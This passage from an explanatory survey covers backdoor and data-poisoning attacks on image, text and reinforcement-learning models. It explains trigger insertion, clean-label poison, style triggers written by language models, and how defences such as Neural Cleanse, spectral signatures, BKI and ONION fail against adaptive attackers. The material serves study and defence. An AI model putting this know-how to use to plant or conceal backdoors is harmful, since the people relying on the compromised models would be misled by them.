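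Reclassification also depends on wrong labels. If a poisoned image shows a correctly labelled airplane with a small square in the corner, a new network would classify it as an airplane, and the test would pass it as clean. The test could still catch images that the attacker has perturbed so heavily that the new network assigns them to another class.

Subtle triggers make poisoned images harder to find, even when the labels are wrong. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean data do not separate well in feature space when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

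### Neural Cleanse

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to filter. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), look for the backdoor in the model itself. If a small sticker makes the model assign any image to one class, then that class has a shortcut that the other classes lack. For each class in turn, the defender searches for the smallest patch that moves clean images of all the other classes into it:

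minimise over m and t: L( f( x × (1 − m) + t × m ), class ) + λ × |m|

The expression inside f is the BadNets pasting formula, with mask m and pattern t. L is the model's loss when the class under test is treated as the correct label, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch. The search adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The result is one patch size per class, and an outlier test then picks out any class whose patch is unusually small. Suppose a model has five classes with patch sizes of 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100. The sizes differ from it by 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 10. The anomaly index divides each difference by 1.4826 times this figure:

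anomaly index = 80 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.4

Wang and colleagues treat a small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Because the test uses the median, one very small patch has little effect on what counts as normal.

They tested six backdoored models, four made with BadNets and two with an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were below 2. The method also flagged uninfected classes in two of the face-recognition models, 23 in one and one in the other. In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed patch was in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it.

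Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on images from every class and that most classes have no backdoor. Saha and colleagues' main attack does not fit the second assumption, because its trigger works only on images from one source class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of attack and propose a modified search for it. Saha and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse, but they expected defences of this type to be hard to adapt to an attack with no visible trigger in the training data.

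### One filter, two attacks

Saha et al. and Zhao et al. both tested the spectral signatures filter on their own poisoned data. Saha et al. made detection easier by specifying which class was poisoned. That class had 900 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter removed 135. Zhao et al. applied the filter to a class of 101 video clips, 30 of them poisoned, and also tested clips with only the trigger or only the perturbation.

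The last column of the table gives the number of poisoned examples that random removal would have caught on average. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many clean video clips the filter removed, so the number for video is based on an assumed total of 45 removed clips, following the usual rule of 1.5 times the number poisoned.

| Poison | Poisoned examples | Caught | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
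| Saha et al., eight class pairs (each) | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Saha et al., one further pair | 100 | 55 | 15 |
| Saha et al., one further pair | 100 | 8 | 15 |
| Zhao et al., trigger and perturbation | 30 | 28 | 13 |
| Zhao et al., trigger only | 30 | 29 | 13 |
| Zhao et al., perturbation only | 30 | 12 | 13 |

For nine of Saha and colleagues' ten pairs, the filter found no poisoned images, which is worse than chance. If the poisoned images had been scattered evenly among the clean ones, it would have found about 15 each time. In each of these nine pairs, at least 135 of the 800 clean images must have been at least as far from the class average as every poisoned image, along the direction the filter used. This can happen when natural variation determines the direction, as in the second version of the worked example, where clean images therefore get the highest scores.

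Saha and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean target images, which they also saw when they plotted the features for one pair. Although the attack moves the features of a poisoned partridge towards those of a patched unicycle, the filter works only if the shift is large compared with the natural differences between photographs of partridges and is shared by most of the poisoned images. The attack pairs each poisoned image with a different patched photograph, so the poisoned images' features do not all move to the same point.

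Tran and colleagues also expect a signature because training strengthens the network's response to the trigger. In Saha and colleagues' attack, the victim trains only the last layer, so the poison cannot change the features.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment differs on each of these points. Every poisoned clip contains the same patch, designed to produce a strong response, and the victim fine-tunes the network on those clips. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the poisoned and clean clips end up far apart in feature space. Their separate tests support this, because the filter caught 29 of 30 clips with the patch alone but did no better than chance with the perturbation alone. The higher poisoning rate also helps the filter. With 30% of the class poisoned, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a distance of about 4.5σ, compared with 7.3σ for Saha and colleagues' 11%.

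Correct labels therefore don't explain why this filter fails. It can detect correctly labelled poisoned images if they contain a visible trigger, but Saha and colleagues' poisoned images share no pattern for the network to learn.

Zhao and colleagues respond that their attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. This does not resolve the problem, because their main experiment already poisoned only about 0.3% of the dataset, and the filter left two of the 30 clips. They needed to retrain the network on the filtered data to find out whether the attack survived.

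### Why Neural Cleanse missed the video backdoor

Neural Cleanse gave the opposite result on the same attack. The backdoored video model's anomaly index stayed below 2, so the method would have classified the model as clean. According to Zhao and colleagues, the patches that Neural Cleanse reconstructs for the other classes affect the network's features in much the same way as the attack's trigger does, so the target class does not stand out.

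Neural Cleanse runs almost the same search that Zhao and colleagues used to make their trigger on a clean model, but repeats it for every class and adds a penalty on patch size. If each class already has a fairly small patch that makes a clean model predict it, a trigger built from one of these patches need not make the target class an outlier. The result therefore fits the suspicion that the trigger is partly an ordinary adversarial patch. It is not conclusive, because the trigger also changes from frame to frame, and Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the reconstructed patches could do the same.

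Other triggers escape detection because they are not patches. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing reconstruction methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, so they fail when it is something else, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

### Data augmentation

Random cropping, flipping and similar changes to the training data can weaken a backdoor even if nobody has found it. This defence adds almost no work, because most developers make these changes anyway.

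This defense works when it removes or distorts the trigger in enough of the training examples, as it did with Turner and colleagues' single corner square. Zhao and colleagues' attack held up much better, still succeeding 56.3% of the time. They attribute this to the strength of their trigger and suggest that an attacker could recover the lost success by poisoning more clips. Their own results cast some doubt on that suggestion, because success did not keep rising as they poisoned more clips.

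Stronger augmentation may do more. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, helps against backdoors.

### Do poisoned examples have to separate?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both rely on poisoned and clean examples separating in feature space. Chen and colleagues thought an attacker would find this separation hard to avoid, because the attacker does not control the network's architecture or training settings, and poison made to resemble the target class in one network might not produce a backdoor that works on new inputs.

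*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites Qi and colleagues (2023) for the later finding that an attacker who knows what type of defence to expect can build an attack that breaks the defence's assumption and still succeeds. Saha and colleagues had already shown that poison can go unnoticed by a filter of this kind, though only with frozen features. Qi and colleagues' objection is broader because it covers attacks designed to leave the poisoned and clean examples mixed together.

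Separation can also fail when nobody has attacked the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes triggers that work on models trained on ordinary data. With activation clustering as the detector, silhouette scores for sets of clean images overlapped with scores for sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher.

### A backdoor as an ordinary feature

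Khaddaj and colleagues go further and argue that no method can detect backdoors in general. One of them, Aleksander Mądry, had helped develop both spectral signatures and the attack by Turner and colleagues.

They support the argument with two examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats on photographs of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. The trained network tended to classify other images as cats when they contained a hat. A dataset in which many cats wear hats is unusual but possible, and nothing in the data distinguishes hats added by an attacker from hats the cats were wearing when photographed.

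The other example has the same effect as a backdoor, but no attacker planted it. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify the image as "tennis ball" because of how that class looks in the dataset. A detector that flags every feature with this effect would also flag the tennis balls, and one that ignores natural-looking features would miss the hats.

Every defence must therefore rely on some assumption about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by that assumption.

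| Assumption | Example of a defence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in feature space | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Poison designed to mix with clean examples |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | Triggers of another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | ISPL, which searches for groups of examples that help each other | Some correctly labelled poison |
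| Many clean examples support every feature the model needs | Training many models on separate parts of the data | Real datasets, where some useful features are rare |

Detection can still work under this argument, but a defence's success rate holds only for attacks that fit its assumption. A developer therefore has to judge whether a real attacker would choose such an attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the model:

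strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average score for the labelled class on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. For a backdoor to succeed, g must be low when k is zero and high when all the poison is present. If it rises from −5 to 5 over 500 poisoned images, the average gain is 0.02 per image, so for some k the gain from one more image must be at least that large. An attacker can't avoid this without weakening the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an even stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and that a defender has as much reason to worry about it.

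They measured strength without knowing the trigger by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimating how much each training image affected the network's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced each other, removed the most suspicious 10% of the dataset and retrained. The table compares this with other defences on three of their eight tests. It shows accuracy on images with the trigger, so a high figure means the defence worked. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures with more robust statistics.

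| Defence | Wrong labels | Correct labels, perturbed images | Correct labels, plain stamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 41.9% | 52.1% |
| Activation clustering | 19.7% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| SPECTRE | 20.2% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| ISPL | 86.2% | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Khaddaj et al. | 85.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% |

Only Khaddaj and colleagues' method did well in all three tests, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. Spectral signatures almost completely stopped Turner and colleagues' perturbation attack, which is further evidence that the filter can find correctly labelled poison with a visible trigger. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both did poorly on wrongly labelled poison, which is surprising given how well they did in their original papers. Khaddaj and colleagues used a different network and wrote their own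 version of spectral signatures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that the early results depended on the test conditions.

The method's assumption also failed in one case. When there were many wrongly labelled poisoned examples, half of them were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding more made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but a defender would have to know to make that change. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for most large models.

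### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The early methods are still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes spectral-signature scoring in its defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their data. Abbasi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that feature-based filters work against many attacks that use patches or wrong labels, while methods that reconstruct the trigger work poorly when the trigger varies between inputs.

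In *SAGE*, a defence against correctly labelled poison, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an expert has already confirmed a few training images, some as clean and some as poisoned. For CIFAR-10 they use 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a detector, so SAGE compares images instead. Han and colleagues first train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together in feature space. The defender then measures how similar each unchecked image is to the 22 checked ones and takes a weighted vote:

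poison score = Σ exp(τ × similarity) over the poisoned examples / Σ exp(τ × similarity) over all the checked examples

The constant τ sets how much the closest matches dominate the score. Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then has about 49 times the weight of a clean one, and the score is 0.83. SAGE would remove this image because it removes any that score 0.5 or more. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

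Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks without triggers, including Shafahi and colleagues' feature collisions, which the hidden-trigger attack builds on. In every test, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and discarded no more than 2% of the dataset, though between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. A defender can therefore detect feature-collision poison, at least when they have examples of it. Han and colleagues did not test Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack itself.

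They also tested four clean-label backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the target class, or 1% of the dataset. One was Narcissus, and the other three come from Wicked Oddities, which keeps a simple trigger and carefully chooses which images of the target class to poison. The table gives attack success rates after each defence. Confusion Training adds randomly mislabelled images so that the network can fit only the poison, and FLARE clusters activations from all the hidden layers.

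| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked Oddities, patch | Wicked Oddities, blended image | Wicked Oddities, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% |
| Confusion Training | 9.9% | 80.7% | 56.8% | 76.1% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% |

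FLARE has the lowest attack success rates against Wicked Oddities, but the models trained on its filtered data were only 46% to 55% accurate on clean images, too inaccurate to use. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% or higher and is the best practical option in the table against Wicked Oddities, though the attacks still succeeded about a quarter to half of the time. Activation clustering stopped Narcissus almost completely but did nothing against Wicked Oddities, so a defender who tested it on only one of these attacks would badly misjudge how well it works.

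SAGE also needs someone to find the first two poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of this kind of poison. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poison they see, they would have to check about 1,400 images to find two. Inspectors' mistakes matter too, because SAGE treats the examples they checked as certain. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean group. The method makes most sense after an incident, when investigators already have some of the poisoned images.

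### Attackers who know the defence

Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who know about them and adapt. Han and colleagues discuss such attackers but did not test against them. They argue that an attacker would not know which images the expert will check, or have access to the network that measures similarity. They see a more serious threat in an attacker who makes the poisoned images less alike, because SAGE relies on two known examples resembling the rest. Making the images less alike might weaken the attack, but only testing would show by how much.

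Wang, Hong and colleagues tested their defence, Trap and Replace, against attackers who knew about it, and report that it still worked. The defender trains the network to reconstruct its input images as well as classify them, which keeps most of the layers from relying on the trigger. The defender then replaces the final layers with new ones trained on a small set of trusted images, without trying to identify the poisoned images.

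There is also a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors in finished models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet misclassifies any input after a tiny change that only someone with a secret key can compute. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure is not enough, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. The attack requires control of training, so someone who can only add images to a dataset cannot carry it out.

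## Filtering poisoned text without trusted data: Chen and Dai

A text trigger usually consists of words, and a defender can measure how much a word matters by deleting it and running the model again. Chen and Dai built their filter, Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), on this idea. Unlike spectral signatures, BKI does not require the defender to guess how many examples are poisoned.

### A trigger sentence in film reviews

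The filter is a response to an attack the same two researchers published a year earlier. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained a classifier on 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. They inserted "I watched this 3D movie" at a random point in some of the negative reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. The method is the same as in BadNets, except that the trigger is a harmless sentence instead of a sticker.

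Their classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as it processes each word in turn. The final layers classify the text from the last hidden state.

The table gives attack success rates for the five-word trigger and two longer versions of it.

| Poisoned reviews | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5% of the dataset) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
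| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's 84.5%. Random insertion often puts the trigger in the middle of another sentence, so someone reading the training data could notice it. At test time, the attacker can put the trigger between two sentences, where it looks natural.

### Scoring each word

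BKI starts from a model trained on the contaminated data. For every word in every training text, it adds two measurements:

score of word i = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞ + ‖h_last − h′_last‖∞

Here hᵢ is the hidden state just after word i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the state just before it. The last hidden state is h_last for the full text and h′_last for the text without word i. The bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any single number in the hidden state.

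Suppose the hidden state has three numbers, and the word "flies" changes it from (0.1, 0.4, −0.2) to (0.2, −0.3, −0.1). The largest change is 0.7. If deleting "flies" changes the last hidden state, and the largest change there is 0.5, the word's score is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. The 0.7 measures the word's immediate effect, and the 0.5 measures how much of its influence lasts to the end of the text.

The second measurement takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to run the network again for every deleted word. For 25,000 film reviews averaging 231 words, that is about 5.8 million runs.

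BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. Chen and Dai found that only some words in a trigger sentence score highly. In "time flies like an arrow", these were "flies" and "arrow", and either could have the higher score in a given text. Keeping five keywords makes it likely that both are included for every poisoned text.

### Finding the trigger word

BKI then pools the keywords of the whole dataset, with a separate entry for each combination of word and label. If the target class is "negative", the entry for "flies" in negative reviews contains all the poison, and ordinary uses of the word in positive reviews do not dilute it. Each entry records how many texts produced the keyword (num) and its mean score. BKI ranks the entries by this formula:

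suspicion = mean score × log₁₀(num) × log₁₀(s / num), with s = (0.1 × n)²

The dataset contains n texts. With 25,000 clean reviews and 500 poisoned ones, n is 25,500 and s is 2,550², or about 6.5 million. The table shows the ranking calculation for three invented words.

| Word | num | Mean score | log₁₀(num) | log₁₀(s / num) | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 480 | 1.2 | 2.68 | 4.13 | 13.3 |
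| Common word | 2,550 | 0.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 5.8 |
| Rare word | 2 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 6.51 | 3.5 |

The mean score favours words with a large effect on the network. The first logarithm lowers the scores of words that may rank high by chance, like the rare word, which has the highest mean score but comes from only two texts. The second logarithm lowers the scores of very frequent words, which would otherwise score higher just because they are frequent.

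The two logarithms always add up to log₁₀(s), so their product is largest when they are equal, which happens when num is a tenth of n. The peak is broad, with a product of 11.1 at 480 texts, 11.6 at 2,550 and 11.3 at 10,000, so the mean score almost entirely determines the ranking over this range. A small dose of poison is harder to find because the product is only 5.8 at ten texts, and a trigger word would need twice the mean score to rank as high as a word at the peak.

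Finally, BKI removes every text that has the top-ranked word among its five keywords, whatever the text's label, and trains a new model on the rest.

### Results on four datasets

Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences on each of four datasets, which gave them 24 backdoored models. The datasets were IMDB film reviews (two classes), DBpedia encyclopedia entries (14 classes), 20 Newsgroups forum posts (20 classes) and Reuters news stories (five classes). All the poisoned texts had wrong labels. The poisoning rate, the ratio of poisoned to clean texts, ranged from 2% to 4%.

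In every case, BKI selected a word from the trigger sentence. At least 90% of the texts it removed were poisoned (its precision), and it removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts (its recall). The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six triggers.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2% | 98.0–99.8% | 9.7–14.7% |
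| DBpedia | 2% | 97.4–100% | 0–2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3% | 92.6–96.5% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Reuters | 4% | 97.5–99.9% | 0.3–11.7% |

The IMDB figures probably reflect ordinary classification errors, although they look like evidence of a surviving backdoor. With only two classes, any misclassified review from the non-target class gets the target label and counts as a successful attack, and a clean model already misclassified 13.3% of reviews. Chen and Dai did not report how often clean models gave triggered texts the target label, which would have settled the question.

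The 11.7% success rate on Reuters is harder to dismiss. BKI missed about nine of the roughly 260 poisoned texts in that test. With a different trigger and the same target class, it caught every poisoned text, and the success rate fell to 3.3%. The missed texts may therefore have preserved part of the backdoor. The result was similar on DBpedia for a variant of BKI that scores pairs of adjacent words. It missed about 24 of 280 poisoned texts, and the attack still succeeded 14.3% of the time.

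A defender would normally run the filter without knowing whether the data is poisoned. BKI always finds a top-ranked word, so it always removes something. Chen and Dai measured the harm from these removals on the four clean datasets.

| Clean dataset | Texts removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.9% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| DBpedia | 6.9% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
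| 20 Newsgroups | 2.5% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| Reuters | 2.0% | 90.9% | 90.7% |

The largest drop, three points on 20 Newsgroups, may be partly due to chance, since the six backdoored models trained on that dataset's unfiltered data ranged from 78.7% to 82.3% accuracy on clean texts. The 6.9% on DBpedia is about 970 texts, nearly as many as one class contains. They must have come from several classes, because losing one of the 14 classes entirely would have lowered accuracy by about seven points.

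### One backdoor and one repeated word

Chen and Dai assume that the attacker plants only one backdoor. If there were two with different triggers, BKI would remove the texts for whichever word ranked higher and leave the other backdoor in place. The defender could run BKI again on the remaining texts, but it has no rule for when to stop, and each extra round would discard more clean data.

The ranking also works only if a particular word recurs across the poisoned texts. An attacker can avoid repeating a word by using a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger. Cui, Yuan and colleagues included both kinds of trigger in their 2022 benchmark, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, choosing texts at random so that some of the poison had correct labels and some did not. The victim model was BERT,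 a pretrained transformer. Transformers process all the words together, so they have no direct counterpart to BKI's first measurement, the change from one word to the next.

Cui and colleagues compared BKI with four other defences, including three that they adapted to filter training data. Those three were originally designed to check incoming texts after deployment.

- **ONION** looks for words that don't fit their context.
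- **STRIP** makes several altered copies of a text. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the model's predictions vary less across the copies when the text contains a trigger.
- **RAP** adds a specially prepared word that, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains, sharply lowers the model's output probability on clean texts but not on triggered ones.
- **CUBE**, Cui and colleagues' own method, is a relative of activation clustering. It groups the texts of each class by their features and keeps only the largest group.

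The table gives attack success rates after retraining. The last row is for a dataset with all the poison removed and nothing else.

| Defence | Inserted rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 77.3% |
| BKI | 15.8% | 33.6% | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| ONION | 29.9% | 49.8% | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| STRIP | 99.8% | 28.6% | 88.7% | 83.5% |
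| RAP | 90.8% | 27.2% | 93.4% | 84.8% |
| CUBE | 15.9% | 24.0% | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| Perfect removal | 12.3% | 15.4% | 32.5% | 29.0% |

BKI did almost as well as perfect removal against inserted words, and reasonably well against an inserted sentence. It did nothing against the other two triggers, which have no fixed word to find. Only CUBE worked on those. The last row also shows that a clean model can misclassify rewritten text about 30% of the time, because rewriting sometimes changes the meaning, so part of the apparent backdoor effect in those two columns is ordinary misclassification.

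### ONION: checking the input instead

BKI is useless to someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed their defence for this situation. It leaves the model alone and cleans each incoming text with the help of GPT-2, an ordinary language model. GPT-2 gives every text a perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict from their context. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures the drop:

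suspicion of word i = perplexity of the full text − perplexity without word i

In one example from the ONION paper, an attacker has inserted the meaningless word "tq" in a sentence about Mick Jagger. Deleting "tq" lowers the sentence's perplexity by 211, and deleting "Jagger" lowers it by 86. Both reductions exceed ONION's threshold, so it removes both words. In the tests, mistakenly removing harmless words like "Jagger" lowered accuracy on clean texts by only about one point on average. Chen and Dai object that ONION only suppresses the backdoor and leaves it in the model.

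Qi and colleagues compared ONION and BKI on SST-2 with four triggers and two types of network. ONION lowered the attack success rate by 44.4 points on average and BKI by 16.1. Chen and Dai built BKI to defend LSTMs against inserted trigger sentences, but in that case it lowered success only from 99.5% to 86.5%. Text length may partly explain BKI's weak results. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, compared with averages of 46 to 272 in Chen and Dai's datasets, and any word in a short text can change the hidden state considerably.

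But length can't explain the disagreement between the two comparisons. With BERT on SST-2 and an inserted sentence as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time after BKI in Qi and colleagues' test, but only 33.6% in Cui and colleagues' benchmark, even though three researchers worked on both papers. ONION's results vary as well. When Cui and colleagues applied it to incoming texts, as its inventors intended, the inserted sentence still worked 95.5% of the time. Each word in a fluent sentence is predictable from the others, so deleting one may not lower the perplexity much.

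### Correct labels and hidden triggers

All of Chen and Dai's poison was mislabelled, but their formulas do not depend on this. BKI scores words by how much they change the hidden state. Its ranking requires only that the poisoned texts share an influential word and a label, and correctly labelled poison can meet that requirement too. A successful trigger must outweigh the contrary evidence in a whole review, so it must be able to change the hidden state a lot. This suggests that correct labels alone need not defeat the filter.

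The inference has a weak point. Chen and Dai expected trigger words to stand out because deleting the trigger returns a poisoned text to its true class. But deleting the trigger from a genuinely positive review leaves a positive review, so the last hidden state may change much less.

A hidden trigger would defeat BKI for a simpler reason, though this too is an inference. BKI scores only words that occur in the training texts, so it could not rank a trigger sentence that first appears at test time. It could then catch the poison only if the poisoned texts happened to share some other influential word. A text attack by Gan and colleagues already uses no trigger and instead replaces words in the poisoned texts with synonyms.

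Backdoor attacks that keep the labels correct can fail on long reviews even without a filter. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, inserted a trigger sentence in correctly labelled IMDB reviews at a 2% poisoning rate. On an LSTM, the attack succeeded 13.0% of the time, no more than the model's ordinary error rate. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on the short texts of SST-2.

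Kirci and Gursoy also strengthened such attacks. The attacker trains a substitute model on the clean data, then poisons the target-class texts that this model is least likely to assign to that class. The reasoning is the same as Turner and colleagues' for images. On IMDB with BERT, this selection raised the success rate of the inserted-sentence attack from 10.0% to 62.0%. With the LSTM, the rate rose only to 16.0%.

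Across 48 combinations of attack, dataset and model, the average success rate rose from 42.2% with randomly chosen texts to 67.7%. The 42.2% figure is probably too low. In six of the random-choice tests, the attack never succeeded and the model's accuracy was 49.9% on SST-2 or exactly 86.0% on a hate-speech dataset. A model that had failed to train and gave every text the same label would be expected to produce these results. Kirci and Gursoy did not test any defences.

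BKI failed against correctly labelled poison in You and Lowd's *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025). They inserted "I watch this 3D movie" into texts of the target class, at a 5% poisoning rate, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time without a defence and 98.9% of the time with BKI. On news stories and blog posts, it succeeded every time with BKI.

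This result counts against the inference above but does not refute it. Cui and colleagues' test, in which BKI removed most of the same kind of backdoor, differed in the labels, the amount of poison and the model, so the labels may not be the cause. CUBE shows the same contrast on SST-2, with an attack success rate of 24.0% in Cui and colleagues' test and 95.2% in You and Lowd's, so the problem is not specific to how BKI scores words. None of these studies ran BKI on an LSTM with correctly labelled poison, which would test the inference directly.

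### Style triggers and human readers

You and Lowd's own attack uses one feature of style as the trigger. A large language model rewrites texts from the target class to have that feature, such as old-fashioned diction or short, choppy sentences, and the labels stay correct. On SST-2, the attack with old-fashioned diction succeeded 99.7% of the time. BKI did not change that rate, while CUBE lowered it to 43.5%.

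Style triggers are also harder for people to spot. You and Lowd asked seven students to pick out the suspicious texts from pages of 20, half of which were poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoned texts the students missed |
|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 22.1% |
| Full biblical style | 36.4% |
| Old-fashioned diction | 45.0% |
| Informal language and slang | 64.3% |

The students caught more than three quarters of the texts with the inserted sentence, the same poison that BKI had failed to filter out. But they had practised on examples and knew that some texts were poisoned. A reviewer checking a real dataset, where perhaps one text in 20 is poisoned, would probably miss more.

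## Backdoors in reinforcement learning through altered rewards

Most of the attacks described so far teach a model to link a trigger with a label. Reinforcement learning has no labels. A program called an agent learns by trial and error, so an attacker has to corrupt the experience it learns from.

At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the current picture in a video game, and takes an action, such as moving a paddle to the right. It then receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. The action also affects the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

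Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there by following its policy. A good action may therefore earn no immediate reward but lead to a state with a high value.

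To learn the action an attacker wants, called the target action, the agent has to try it when it observes the trigger and earn more reward from it than from the alternatives. The attacker can't simply label a triggered image with the target action.

### TrojDRL: a patch and a fixed reward

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) carried out one of the first attacks of this kind, on agents learning six Atari games. During training, they pasted a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of some frames. They then set the agent's reward to +1 if it took the target action and to −1 otherwise.

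The penalty matters as much as the bonus. The training method they attacked strengthens an action according to its advantage:

advantage = return after the action − value of the state

Suppose that in triggered states the target action earns +1 and every other action earns −1. If the agent takes the target action half the time and later rewards don't matter, a triggered state is worth 0 on average, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and any other action has an advantage of −1. If every action earned +1, triggered states would have a high value, but no action would have an advantage over the others.

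Kiourti and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of access. The weaker attacker can tamper only with the training environment. It changes the picture and the reward, and has to wait for the agent to try the target action by itself. The stronger attacker, such as an outside company that trains the agent, can also override the agent's choices. It forces the target action in half of the triggered states and another action in the rest, so that the agent experiences both rewards. In a third, untargeted version, the attacker forces random actions and rewards them all, so the agent learns to act at random when the patch appears.

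For the targeted attacks, adding the trigger to 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) was enough. The agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the trigger, and scored about as well as clean agents when they did not. The table shows the average number of steps before an agent lost a life in Breakout, a game in which the player must keep hitting a ball with a paddle.

| Agent | Trigger in every state | No trigger |
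|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack, actions overridden | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted attack, actions left alone | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Clean | 723 | 613 |

About 20 steps pass between hits of the ball, so the triggered agents soon missed it. The differences in the last column mean little, because the number of steps varied widely between runs.

### What carried over from image classifiers

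TrojDRL pastes its patch with the same mask formula as BadNets. According to Reese and colleagues, because of this similarity the TrojAI evaluation team turned to simpler, non-image triggers to set its reinforcement learning models apart from its image models.

The attacker's two goals also carried over. The agent should take the target action when the trigger is present and earn as much as a clean agent when it isn't. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) keeps both goals for an attack that leaves the rewards unaltered. Kiourti and colleagues added a third condition, that the trigger should hardly affect a clean agent. Zhao and colleagues' video experiments lacked this control. The clean agent in the table meets the condition.

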